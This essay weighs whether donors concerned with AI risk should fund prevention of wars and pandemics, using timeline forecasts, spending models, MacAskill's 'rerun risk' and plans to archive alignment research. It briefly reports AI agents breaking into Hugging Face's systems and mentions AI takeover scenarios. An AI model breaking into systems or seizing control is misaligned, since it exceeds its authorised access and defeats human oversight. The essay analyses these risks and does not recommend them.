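People's beliefs about the cause of a catastrophe may matter more than the cause itself. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether Covid came from animals or from a laboratory accident, and the dispute added to the hostility between America and China. A natural pandemic that people wrongly believed to be an attack could damage cooperation as much as a real attack.

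A disaster caused by AI would be the most useful warning, because people would not have to draw lessons about AI from a different danger. In one small example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the company then gave outside investigators the kind of access that safety groups usually struggle to get. If an AI system killed thousands of people without anyone using it as a weapon, every government would have reason to fear its own systems.

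But if one country used AI to defeat another, other countries might conclude only that they needed it too. The bombing of Hiroshima showed the world how terrible nuclear weapons were, and within two weeks Stalin had set up a special committee to speed up work on the Soviet bomb.

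## Short timelines and the cost of waiting

The view that AGI is too close for donors to worry about other catastrophes combines two claims. One is that some chances to make AI safer will be gone in a few years, so donors who wait will miss them. The other is that a catastrophe probably won't happen before AGI, so preventing one would protect little AI safety work.

A donor can accept either claim and reject the other. If governments were about to settle the rules for building AGI, funding AI policy would be urgent even if AGI were 40 years away, which would leave plenty of time for a war to happen first. If AGI were three years away, a war would probably not happen first, but another gift to alignment groups would still achieve little if they already had more money than they could use.

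### The chance that a catastrophe comes first

Suppose global catastrophes happen at a constant rate of h a year, and AGI arrives at a constant rate of g a year. In any short period before either has happened, the chances of a catastrophe and of AGI are in the ratio h to g. The probability that the catastrophe comes first is therefore h/(h + g).

Forecasters usually give a median, the date by which they think there is a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived. Dividing 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) by the number of years until that date gives g. If the median is 5 years away, g is about 13.9% a year. If h is 1% a year, the probability that the catastrophe comes first is 1/(1 + 13.9), or about 7%.

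| Median time to AGI | Catastrophe first, at 1% a year | Catastrophe first, at 3% a year | Catastrophe in the last ten years before AGI, at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 7% | 18% | 5% |
| 20 years | 22% | 46% | 8% |
| 50 years | 42% | 68% | 9% |

An annual rate of 1% means one catastrophe a century on average. The twentieth century had two world wars and the 1918 influenza, which suggests a rate nearer 3%. But Clare's estimate for a great-power war deadlier than the Second World War comes to only about 0.13% a year. At that rate, if the median time to AGI is 5 years, the chance that such a war happens before AGI is about 1%.

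The formula assumes that both rates are constant and that neither event affects the other before it happens. A constant g with a 5-year median implies a one in four chance that AGI takes more than ten years. If AGI were certain to arrive in exactly five years, the chance of a catastrophe before it would be about 5% instead of 7%.

These percentages are upper limits on how often preventing a catastrophe could protect AI safety work before AGI. No donor can prevent every catastrophe, and some catastrophes would do little harm to that work.

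Safety groups could also recover before AGI arrives. After a war 40 years before AGI, for example, they would have decades to train new researchers and find new donors. If they always recovered fully within ten years, only a catastrophe in the last ten years before AGI would leave them weaker when it arrived. The last column of the table includes only those catastrophes, and assumes that they don't delay AGI. The chance of one barely rises with longer timelines, from 8% at 20 years to 9% at 50. So for someone who expects AGI late, the argument that preventing catastrophes protects AI safety work depends heavily on how long the damage lasts.

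### Timelines in late 2026

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive range from 2027 to the middle of the century. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares several. In a survey in April and May 2026, LEAP, a panel of AI experts and experienced forecasters, gave a median of 2050. The survey used a strict definition, under which AI must outperform experts in the top tenth at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. In October the investor Nathan Benaich predicted AGI in 2027 in his yearly *State of AI Report*, but didn't define the term. Of the ten predictions in the previous edition, he judged two right, five partly right and three wrong.

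Much of the recent change in forecasts follows METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

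Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* how uncertain the estimate is. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not resemble messier work. Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

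A doubling of the pace of AI progress would matter a good deal if it spread to the whole industry and lasted. If AGI had been 20 years away at the old pace, it would be 10 years away at the new one. For a catastrophe with a 1% yearly rate, the chance that it happens before AGI would fall from 22% to 13%.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, calculated from METR's figures that the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of that scenario (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The group now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress, meaning AI that a company would rather have for research than the world's best human researchers working without AI. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, had previously given this only a 50% chance before 2029. According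 to Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, the group also puts the chance of AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027 at 35–65%.

Tadepalli endorsed METR's findings but thinks people are reading too much into them. METR measured how much AI is speeding up AI research. People who expect AGI much later often accept that AI will automate that research, but doubt that this would quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything else, because, for example, collecting data on other kinds of work could take a long time. METR's evidence doesn't address this doubt.

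The AI Futures Project's own forecasts have also changed a lot in a year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead described their timelines as only slightly shorter than before (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026), but three months later they brought them forward sharply. Forecasts that change this quickly could also move later again.

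Other well-known commentators have shortened their timelines too, though many sceptics remain. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months.

Past forecasts give some reason to distrust the longer timelines. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Experienced forecasters and the public underestimated AI most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an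 AI system's solution to one of those, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Todd is on the LEAP panel and made the same mistake. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, which was more than most of the panel expected. AI scored 94% by September. This is a reason to expect AGI before the panel's median of 2050, though it does not show how long before. Unlike mathematics, much of the work in the panel's definition of AGI does not have answers that a computer can check. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

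For the donor, the disagreement changes the chance that a catastrophe comes first by a factor of nearly twenty. If the median is one year away, as the AI Futures Project's estimate roughly implies, a catastrophe with a rate of 1% a year has a little over a 1% chance of coming first. With the LEAP panel's median of 2050, the chance is about 26%. A donor who thinks the two views are equally likely should take the average, about 14%, nearly all of which comes from the longer timeline. Using only a single best guess of five years would give 7%, about half the average.

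### AI development as a cause of war

The formula treats h and g as unrelated, but building advanced AI could itself make war more likely. The political scientist James Fearon argued in a 1995 article that because war destroys things both sides could have shared, there should almost always be a settlement that both would prefer. He gave three reasons why rational governments might not reach one: they cannot trust each other's promises, each hides how strong it is, or they are fighting over something they cannot divide.

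Rapid progress in AI could make promises between countries much harder to trust. Suppose one country is a year away from AI that would let it overpower every rival. It can promise not to use the AI that way, but once it has the AI, nobody will be able to punish it for breaking the promise. A rival that expects this might attack while it still can. The same could happen if AI helped one side find and destroy all of the other's nuclear weapons in a single strike, because fear of retaliation deters nuclear attacks today.

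Faster research would also give governments more secrets and weapons that had not existed a year earlier, so they would find it harder to judge each other's strength. A government that wrongly believed its enemy was close to a breakthrough might attack needlessly. A dictator who expected AI to replace soldiers and officials might also worry less about how unpopular a war would be.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) also suggests that war between great powers may be especially likely just before superintelligence. The danger might pass afterwards, either because one country had become too strong to challenge or because several had used AI to agree on a stable division of power. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) adds that systems a little short of AGI could help people make biological weapons or run huge swarms of drones.

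AI could also prevent wars, perhaps by helping governments to negotiate or to inspect a rival's weapons without revealing other secrets. But governments would have to trust such tools before relying on them, and the danger of war could rise before they do. Forethought also raises the possibility that very fast progress could put one country so far ahead that its rivals would have no time to react.

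The nearest precedent is mildly reassuring. Only the United States had nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1949. It did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its lead, although some people urged it to, and the Soviet Union did not start a war to stop it from building more. But a few dozen bombs gave the United States much less power than superintelligent AI might give its owner.

Even complete uncertainty about whether AI will raise or lower the risk of war gives some reason for concern. If AI is equally likely to divide the yearly risk by ten or multiply it by ten, the expected risk is (0.1 + 10)/2, or about five times the present risk. If AI only triples the yearly risk of catastrophe, h, from 1% to 3%, the chance that a catastrophe comes before AGI rises from 7% to 18%, assuming a median of five years until AGI.

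The danger may also depend more on how fast AI advances than on how many years pass. Suppose the race to AGI adds one tenth of g to the catastrophe rate, h (the one tenth is an invented figure). With a median of one year, g is 69% a year, so h rises from 1% to 7.9% a year. The chance that a catastrophe comes first is then about 10%, instead of a little over 1%. On this assumption, a shorter timeline doesn't reduce the total danger much, because the danger per year is higher.

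This strengthens the case for preventing war, but not the case for every group working on it. A treaty limiting warheads would do little to reassure a government that feared a rival's data centres. Agreements on who controls advanced AI and how countries share its benefits would address that fear more directly. AI policy groups may be better placed than traditional arms-control groups to work on these agreements, and they may have only a year or two to do so.

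### An early plea not to wait

Groups working on AI risk argued that funding was urgent long before most people expected AGI within a decade. In the 2015 appeal *MIRI Fundraiser*, Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote that he would very likely take $10 million immediately over $20 million in five years. Money has to grow by about 15% a year to double in five years, so if he was right, donors who expected a lower return should have given at once.

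Soares gave two reasons for urgency that did not depend on AGI being close. He expected large funders to enter the field within a few years, which would make each of MIRI's dollars less important. He also thought researchers were just beginning to decide how to study AI alignment, and that MIRI could influence them much more in 2015 than in 2018.

Soares was right that larger funders would come. Open Philanthropy made its first grant on AI risk that August and had given $243.5 million by late 2022 (Cook and Corlouer, 2022, *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*). It is much less clear that early money achieved more than later money. MIRI later decided that its main research had made too little progress, and turned towards warning the public and policymakers.

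One small donor who commented on the appeal could not judge MIRI's research and wanted to wait until mainstream AI researchers had accepted the group, but expected a donation to do less good by then. A donor who waits can learn which groups are worth funding, so waiting has some value even when the money is needed urgently.

### Models of when to spend

Cook and Corlouer built a mathematical model of this choice, in which one funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder spends some on research and some on gaining influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. The more research and influence the funder has accumulated when AGI arrives, the better the chance that AGI goes well. A computer searches for the spending plan that gives the best overall chance.

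The table gives their best yearly spending for the years 2022–2030, as an approximate percentage of the funder's capital.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Short timelines raise the best rate in every row, most of all when safety is hard. If safety is hard, a small amount of work makes little difference, so the funder does better to save for a large effort, unless AGI is so close that there is no time to save.

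In the model, returns to spending diminish steeply. Doubling a year's research spending increases that year's progress by only 23%, and doubling spending on influence increases it by 15%. Spending $10 million a year on research for ten years therefore produces about five times as much progress as spending the whole $100 million in the tenth year, so a funder who waits cannot easily catch up. Influence also halves in about three years and becomes more expensive as others compete for it.

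Cook and Corlouer allowed for other catastrophes by reducing the value of success by 2% for each year it takes to arrive. The reduction covers extinction from other causes, lesser disasters that make AI safety work useless, and unknown dangers. They thought the figure could be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%, and a higher figure makes it better to spend sooner. In their model, a likely war is a reason to spend on AI safety quickly, before the war makes the money useless. But the model's funder cannot spend money on preventing the war, so we can't use the model to decide which of the two groups our donor should choose.

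It does give a rough idea of how losing money would affect the chance of success. With their best guesses for everything else, halving the funder's starting capital lowered that chance, after the yearly reduction, from about 32% to 22%. Cutting capital to a tenth lowered it to 9%. These figures are no more reliable than the guesses behind them, and Cook said he had sometimes spent no more than five minutes on a guess.

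One of those guesses, that the money would grow by 20% a year at first, was soon out of date. Cook and Corlouer published the model on 24 October 2022. They had estimated AI safety's share from a total of $32.3 billion, more than half of which was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, and his exchange, FTX, filed for bankruptcy less than three weeks later. In a version added at the end of November, Cook varied nearly all the assumptions at random and let the capital shrink as well as grow. The best fixed spending rate was then 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% afterwards.

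Michael Dickens, who writes about how donors should use their money, found lower rates with a simpler model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*. In the model, donors decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research, without knowing when AGI will arrive or how much research it will take to make it safe. If they have funded enough research when AGI arrives, humanity survives, and otherwise everyone dies. If the median arrival date is 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3% of capital a year. If the median is only ten years away, the best rate is 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% afterwards if AGI hasn't arrived. If the median is 100 years away, donors should spend nothing for the first 50 years.

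The rates are lower partly because Dickens counts money left over after AGI as valuable, whereas Cook and Corlouer care only about whether AGI goes well. In an earlier version of Dickens's model, leftover money had no value, and the best rates were much higher, sometimes 100% of the budget.

The models also differ on how money becomes research. Dickens assumes that donors can turn any amount into research instantly, so they lose nothing by waiting unless AGI arrives first. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a sudden rush of spending is wasteful, and influence costs more if the funder buys it later. Dickens also leaves out catastrophes unrelated to AI, which removes one reason to spend sooner.

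Cook and Corlouer seem closer to the truth about returns, since a new research group takes years to hire and train people. But their model leaves out safety research funded by others, which they considered its biggest weakness. This matters more now that AI companies and governments fund much of the work. Their finding that donors were spending too little, at no more than 3% a year, is also out of date. The thirteen funders in Manifund's survey expected to more than triple their AI safety grants between 2025 and 2026.

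A commenter asked Dickens what would change if people rather than money were scarce. He replied that researchers can't save their time for later, but they can use it to recruit and train others. Using one set of invented figures, he found that everyone should only recruit and train until 2050, then put about 30% of each decade's work into research. Such a plan would be very vulnerable to a catastrophe, because a war in 2049 could kill many of the trainees before they had produced any research.

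### Whether effort counts most on short timelines

If AGI is very close, funding may be urgent and still achieve little. Forethought compared how much good the same person or funder could do if AI fully automated AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each date was.

People often argue that effort matters most if powerful AI arrives in 2027, because fewer people are preparing for that and the risk of AI taking over is higher. Forethought replies that preventing a takeover is worth more if the world that follows is good. In its two sets of estimates, a future without an AI takeover is worth 29% and 54% more if powerful AI arrives in 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because sudden progress in 2027 would make it easier for a very small group to seize power. The value is lower again for 2045, largely because China becomes more likely to lead. On these estimates, cutting takeover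 risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case does as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policy experts who can start immediately probably achieve that much more if the date is 2027. For funders it leans towards 2035, partly because it doubts that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2027. New projects need time to hire and train staff. Money that grows by 10–25% a year, as the effective altruism movement's resources have in the past, also becomes two to six times as large over the eight extra years.

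The estimates are weak evidence. Forethought published them as a rough research note and warned that making them on a different day could easily have reversed the ranking. They also date from January 2026, before METR's assessment. A funder who now considers 2027 twice as likely as 2035 should prioritise the 2027 case even if each dollar would do 50% more good in the 2035 case.

The reasoning still weakens the advice to ignore other catastrophes. If a funder's money does the most good in the 2035 case, it makes sense to ask whether a war would waste it in that case. If the risk of a catastrophe is 1% a year, the chance of one by the end of 2035 is about 9%, compared with about 1% by the end of 2027.

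### When to build superintelligence

The people who decide when to build and release AI also lose something by waiting. Bostrom asked when people alive today should want superintelligence, considering only their own interests. He assumed that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and extend this to about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would increase their life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below about 97%.

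In practice developers could wait, and in his main models Bostrom assumes that safety work gradually lowers the risk while they do. The best delay is then often a few months or years, and it is longest when the starting risk is high and safety work makes slow but steady progress. In many cases the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before releasing it, because researchers can learn most from the actual system.

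These short delays depend on Bostrom setting aside future generations and what he calls "arcane" matters, such as the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation. He does not treat the results as policy advice, because nobody fully controls when AGI arrives and a badly run pause could push the work into secret or military projects.

Leaving out future generations greatly changes how long developers should wait to launch advanced AI. In a model by Binder, summarised by Bostrom, they should stop waiting when the yearly improvement in the chance of success falls to the level of the yearly background danger. Suppose AI risk is 20% and another year of work would cut it to 19%. The chance of success would rise from 80% to 81%, a relative improvement of 1.25%. Someone who cares about humanity's survival and puts other existential risks at 0.1% a year should wait.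 But people with 40 years left to live have roughly a 2.5% chance of dying each year, so for their own sake they should launch.

A global catastrophe would raise the background danger. Bostrom thinks that if death rates change sharply around the time AGI becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than fall. In his model, doubling them only modestly shortens the best pause before deploying AGI. A war during that pause could do more damage to safety work than the same war a few years earlier, because Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest in the first weeks and months of a pause, when researchers can test the system they are worried about. A government at war might not wait for the results of those tests.

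## Catastrophes that strike after advanced AI is built

If AGI arrives soon, most of the wars and pandemics that a donor might prevent would come after it. MacAskill argues that these catastrophes could still affect AI risk, even if developers had built advanced AI safely. If a nuclear war ten years later destroyed the data centres, the chip factories and most of the people who understand them, the survivors' descendants would eventually develop AI again and would have to make it safe a second time.

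MacAskill calls the extra existential risk from further attempts at the transition to AGI "Sisyphus risk", after the figure in Greek myth who must push the same boulder uphill forever. A plainer name is "rerun risk". It arises only if the setback comes after AGI, because an earlier setback delays the dangerous transition without making humanity go through it again.

Beckstead's case for taking survivable disasters seriously relied on the chance that civilisation would never recover, whereas MacAskill's relies on recovery. MacAskill thinks that even if a catastrophe killed 99.9% of people, the chance of regaining today's technology would be well over 95%, and that recovery would bring humanity back to AGI.

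MacAskill published the argument as a draft for comment. He said he had used AI wherever he could and had gone from the basic idea to the text in about a day. One reader noticed that the draft defined the first run as lasting until the world had both aligned superintelligence and good global governance, by which time a collapse would be much less likely. MacAskill agreed that the run should end once people have solved alignment, even for superintelligence, and said that AI often lets concepts shift in this way. The arithmetic is easy to check, but most of the numbers are illustrations rather than estimates.

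### The arithmetic of a second attempt

Let p be the probability of an existential catastrophe in one run through the dangerous period, and q the probability that a setback follows a run that went well. For a rerun to end in catastrophe, humanity has to survive the first run (1 − p), suffer a setback (q) and then fail (p). If there is at most one setback:

total risk = p + (1 − p)qp

MacAskill sets p at about 17%, Ord's estimate of all existential risk this century, and supposes q is 10%. The second term is then 0.83 × 0.10 × 0.17, or 1.4 percentage points, which raises the total to 18.4%.

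The effect is proportionally much larger for nuclear war, which Ord thinks has only about a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe directly. If there is a 5% chance that a nuclear war after AGI causes a setback, and a 10% chance that the rerun ends in catastrophe, the indirect risk is 0.5%. That brings the total to 0.6%, six times the direct figure. But MacAskill chose the 5% only as an illustration. If it were 0.5%, the total would be 0.15%. For engineered pandemics, a 10% chance of a setback and the same rerun risk would add one percentage point to Ord's 3.3%.

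Humanity could also suffer several setbacks. Let E be the probability that it eventually suffers an existential catastrophe, and assume that every run is as dangerous as the first. After each setback humanity is back where it started and faces E again, so E = p + (1 − p)qE. This rearranges to:

E = p/(1 − (1 − p)q)

If p and q are both 10%, E is 11.0%. If q rises to 50%, E is 18.2%, because humanity would then go through the danger nearly twice on average.

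With p and q both at 10%, cutting p by one percentage point lowers E by about 1.09 points, while cutting q by one point lowers it by 0.11. The effect of p is about ten times as large because p applies to every run, while q matters only by causing extra runs. The ratio of the two effects is (1 − q)/(p(1 − p)). If q stays at 10%, the ratio is about 19 when p is 5% but only 3.6 when p is 50%. So up to p = 50%, people who think AI is more dangerous have more reason to care about setbacks, relative to the first run. If p is very low, repeating a run adds little risk.

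Equal cuts may not be equally difficult, though. A commenter suggested comparing proportional cuts instead, which makes a difference when setbacks are likely. If p is 10% and q is 50%, cutting p by a tenth lowers E by 1.7 points and cutting q by a tenth lowers it by 1.4.

The donor's gift to the nuclear group would reduce rerun risk only if it made war less likely after AGI is built, not just this year. A lasting treaty might do that, but a campaign that calms one crisis probably would not.

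The rerun might also be more or less dangerous than the first. MacAskill expects it to be more dangerous, because he thinks today's society is handling AI unusually well compared with the societies that might replace it. If AI risk is 5% the first time and 20% the second, a 10% chance of a setback adds about 1.9 percentage points, almost 40% of the original risk. If survivors took the catastrophe as a warning and became more careful, the added risk would be smaller.

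### How a setback could follow AGI

A civilisation with aligned superintelligence might still collapse, since rival states could each control an aligned system and go to war. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists highly destructive technologies as a challenge separate from AI takeover. In his draft, MacAskill suggests that AI could make it easy to design deadly germs long before anyone had built adequate defences, or that an arms race could greatly enlarge nuclear arsenals before a war. A failed AI takeover could wreck the power grid. He also describes a slower route to collapse, in which frightened societies ban advanced AI and falling birth rates leave too few people to maintain complex industries.

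One commenter thought 10% was too high a probability for a setback caused by a pandemic, because germs cannot kill robots, robots don't need farms, and a few AI systems could hold the practical knowledge of almost every trade. This is a good objection if robots can already run mines, power stations and chip factories when the pandemic comes. If AI can design germs several years before robots can do that work, a pandemic in those years could still cause a setback by killing the people who do it.

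Settlements beyond Earth would eventually make a total collapse much less likely, but several commenters expected them to take a long time. One estimated that civilisation could double its energy use about 40 times before it needed to leave the solar system, which would take about 40 years at one doubling a year.

MacAskill thinks q would be lower if a single trusted coalition controlled the leading AI system, since fewer governments could then start a world war. But one reader pointed out that rivals might attack to stop such a coalition from forming, even if they expected it to be kind.

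Only some disasters after AGI would force people to develop it again. MacAskill defines a setback as a return to the technology of at least 100 years earlier. Some readers thought losing ten years might be enough if AGI was recent. Another suggested judging a setback by whether the catastrophe destroys every aligned superintelligence. If even one survived and people could still run it, they would not have to solve alignment from scratch.

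### What survivors could recover

MacAskill expects survivors to lose most of what people now know about alignment. Almost all of that knowledge is stored in digital files. Solid-state drives may begin to lose data after a few years without power, and the moving parts in hard drives seize up. Nature Asia's *Glass offers a clear method for long-term data storage* (2026) puts the lifespan of magnetic tapes and hard disks at a few years to a few decades.

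However, files can outlive the devices that hold them, because people can copy them almost for free. *About the EA Archive* is an appeal to download writing from the effective altruism movement. The archive's core collection is only 2 GB, and if many people around the world keep copies, at least one is more likely to survive a terrible war.

Suppose drives last ten years and each community that holds a copy has a 90% chance of moving it to a new drive in time. One community's copy then has a 35% chance of lasting a century. With ten communities acting independently, the chance that at least one copy lasts is about 99%. But if nobody can make new drives, all ten copies fail together. Copying would therefore work well if New Zealand, say, kept its computers and could replace them, but badly if the whole world lost electronics for two generations.

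Old AI systems would be harder to keep running than to store. A trillion weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, take up about 2 TB at two bytes each. *Laser writing in glass for dense, fast and efficient archival data storage* describes storing 4.8 TB on a glass plate 12 centimetres square, and its accelerated ageing tests on a cheaper glass suggest that data could last more than 10,000 years. But to use the weights, survivors would need working chips, compatible software and a lot of electricity. Chips and circuit boards decay, so MacAskill thinks a later society would have to reinvent much of the computer industry before it could switch on an old system.

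One commenter was more hopeful, suggesting that some of the old machines would still work for the first couple of decades and that survivors could ask the AI how to preserve its weights and make simple replacement parts. This seems plausible if a power station and a data centre survive in the same safe region, and if hungry people are willing to use electricity to run the data centre.

Researchers also have skills that they have never written down, such as knowing which odd result to worry about. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi define such tacit knowledge as knowledge that people have not put into words and perhaps cannot (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). Their 1995 paper, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argues that it is crucial to designing nuclear weapons. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, anyone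 rebuilding the weapons would partly have to reinvent them rather than copy old plans.

The United States had a small version of this problem with Fogbank, a secret material in its W76 warhead. Trouble making more of it caused $69 million in cost overruns and a delay of at least a year, according to *Nuclear Weapons*, a 2009 report by GAO, Congress's spending watchdog. GAO said that officials had kept few records in the 1980s and almost all the experts had since left. In answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the weapons agency denied losing the knowledge but admitted that retirements had made the task harder. It eventually made Fogbank that it considered at least as good as the original. Poor management also contributed to the delay. But the agency had money, laboratories and a functioning country around it, which survivors of a collapse would not have.

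Later researchers would at least have strong reasons to look for old knowledge. Matt Putz, a visiting scholar at Forethought, expects historians and investors to spend heavily on recovering it, because anyone who knew which technologies had succeeded could get rich. People would also know that an earlier civilisation had built something like AGI, which might lead them to regulate it sooner. But investors could use the same records to develop AI faster. Another commenter therefore thought the amount of alignment knowledge that survived mattered less than whether it survived better than the knowledge needed to build powerful AI.

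People might also rediscover alignment methods without records. Peter Salib, another commenter, pointed out that many of today's methods are closely related to those that make AI capable. Reinforcement learning, for example, rewards a model for good answers, and developers use it both to improve a model's skills and to shape its behaviour. A society that had reinvented it to improve skills would probably soon think of using it to shape behaviour. It is still uncertain whether such methods will be enough to align superintelligence.

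### Chance and ignorance

The formulas treat each run as independent, but much of the risk people assign to AI reflects ignorance rather than chance. A commenter named Simon compared a fair coin with one that has either two heads or two tails, where nobody knows which. Before the first toss, each coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. If both land heads, the fair coin may still land tails next time, but the other coin never will.

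Alignment may be like the second coin. Suppose AI risk is 10% on the first run, and consider two explanations.

In the first case, every attempt to build AGI has a 10% chance of going wrong, whatever happened before. If humanity survives one attempt and then suffers a setback, it faces the same 10% risk again. If the chance of a setback is 10%, rerun risk is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.9 percentage points.

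In the second case, there is a 90% chance that alignment is so easy that every attempt succeeds, and a 10% chance that it is so hard that every attempt fails. The first attempt still has a 10% chance of failing. But if humanity survives it, alignment must be easy, so the second attempt will succeed too and rerun risk is zero.

In *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*, Ord called this a key point but added that people's beliefs often fall between these extremes. Someone might think that each attempt has a fixed chance of failing but not know what that chance is. The table shows four sets of beliefs that all give a 10% chance of failure on the first attempt, with a 10% chance of one setback.

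| Belief about the chance of failure per attempt | Risk in a second run, after surviving the first | Added to total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 10% | 10% | 0.9 points |
| Equally likely to be 2% or 18% | 9.3% | 0.84 points |
| 80% likely to be 1%, 20% likely to be 46% | 6.4% | 0.58 points |
| 90% likely to be 0%, 10% likely to be 100% | 0% | 0 points |

In the second row, survival is only weak evidence that the lower figure is right, because humanity would probably have survived in either case. The objection removes most of the rerun risk only if people think alignment is almost certain to work or almost certain to fail.

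Surviving once also shows only that alignment was easy enough for the people who did it. Suppose a method always works when developers test their systems for six months, and always fails when they don't. A second set of developers could know the method but skip the tests because they are in a hurry. Whether developers rush depends on politics and luck, as does the risk that a small group uses AI to seize power, so the first success is little evidence about either.

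MacAskill accepted Simon's point but thought it also weakened the case for alignment research today. If alignment is bound to succeed or bound to fail, working on it can't change the result, so donors should focus mostly on the cases where effort makes a difference. This is only a partial answer, because alignment might be hard but solvable. Work today would then decide whether the first run succeeds, and the second run would be easy for anyone who still had the solution but dangerous if the solution had been lost.

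The risk from engineered pandemics looks more like repeated chance, as MacAskill also noted. Getting through one century without a disastrous release does not mean that nobody will cause one in the next. The distinction therefore reduces rerun risk more for AI than for biology.

### Saving money for after AGI

MacAskill concludes that donors should save somewhat more of their money for the period after AGI. If humanity could still suffer a setback then, there would still be wars and pandemics to prevent, and Ord argues that preventing them would be worth more than it is now. Suppose the long-run future will be worth V if humanity gets through the transition to superintelligence, and there is a 10% risk that it will not. The future's expected value is 0.90V today and V after a successful transition, so saving the world from some other disaster becomes about 11% more valuable. Ord says the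 effect is not huge with these numbers.

An 11% gain could easily disappear. A commenter argued that aligned AGI would probably create enormous wealth, so existing savings might add little to what other people could then spend. Savings that grew with the economy would keep their share of the total, but the donor would need to have chosen the right assets and still own them after a political upheaval. Money saved for use after a collapse is even less secure, because a disaster that destroyed the new wealth would probably destroy the savings too.

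Saving also means giving up a chance to make the first run safer, and at p = q = 10%, lowering p by one percentage point is worth ten times as much as lowering q by one point. Rerun risk is a reason to count leftover money as valuable, which Cook and Corlouer's spending model did not do. But it isn't a strong reason to hold back a grant that an alignment group could use well this year. The case for saving is stronger when nobody can spend the money usefully before AGI. A donor could keep some of that money ready for the first months after AGI, when dangerous weapons might spread faster than governments could respond.

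### Archiving alignment knowledge

Storing alignment research would cost far less. *Preserving and continuing alignment research*, an earlier plan on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes sending "alignment backup kits" around the world, with small grants for people who put them somewhere safe. It compares storage materials, including paper, CDs and glass. Good paper might last more than 500 years, and anyone who knows the language can read it. CDs might last 50 years, which is too short if survivors needed a century to rebuild computers. Glass could last far longer than either, but reading it takes advanced equipment.

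That drawback matters less for alignment than for farming or medicine. Nobody needs to know how to align AGI until they are close to building it, and by then they should be able to make a good microscope and a computer to decode the data. They would still have to know that the glass existed and why it mattered, so it would be sensible to put a short explanation on paper or metal and the details on a medium that stores data more densely. Project Silica (2026), the Microsoft team behind the plates, finished its research in 2025 and describes the laser as the only remaining obstacle to selling the technology.

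Archival film is already available, and GitHub's *Arctic Code Vault* uses it to store 21 TB of public software in a disused coal mine on Svalbard. The reels are meant to last 1,000 years, and each includes a readable guide. GitHub's *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed* describes the company's later addition of a "Tech Tree", a collection of works explaining computers and the technologies behind them. Film of this kind costs about $30 per gigabyte, so recording a 2 GB collection of alignment papers would cost roughly $60, excluding storage and the work of choosing what to include.

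An archive can also go out of date quickly. GitHub copied the software for its Arctic vault in February 2020, before most of today's alignment research existed, and left out most large files, which would include the weights of many trained models. An archive made in 2026 would have a worse gap, because nobody has yet aligned a superintelligence, and the method that eventually works would be the most useful thing to record. AI companies may keep that method secret. A donor could pay for yearly updates and try to persuade the companies to deposit sealed copies of their methods.

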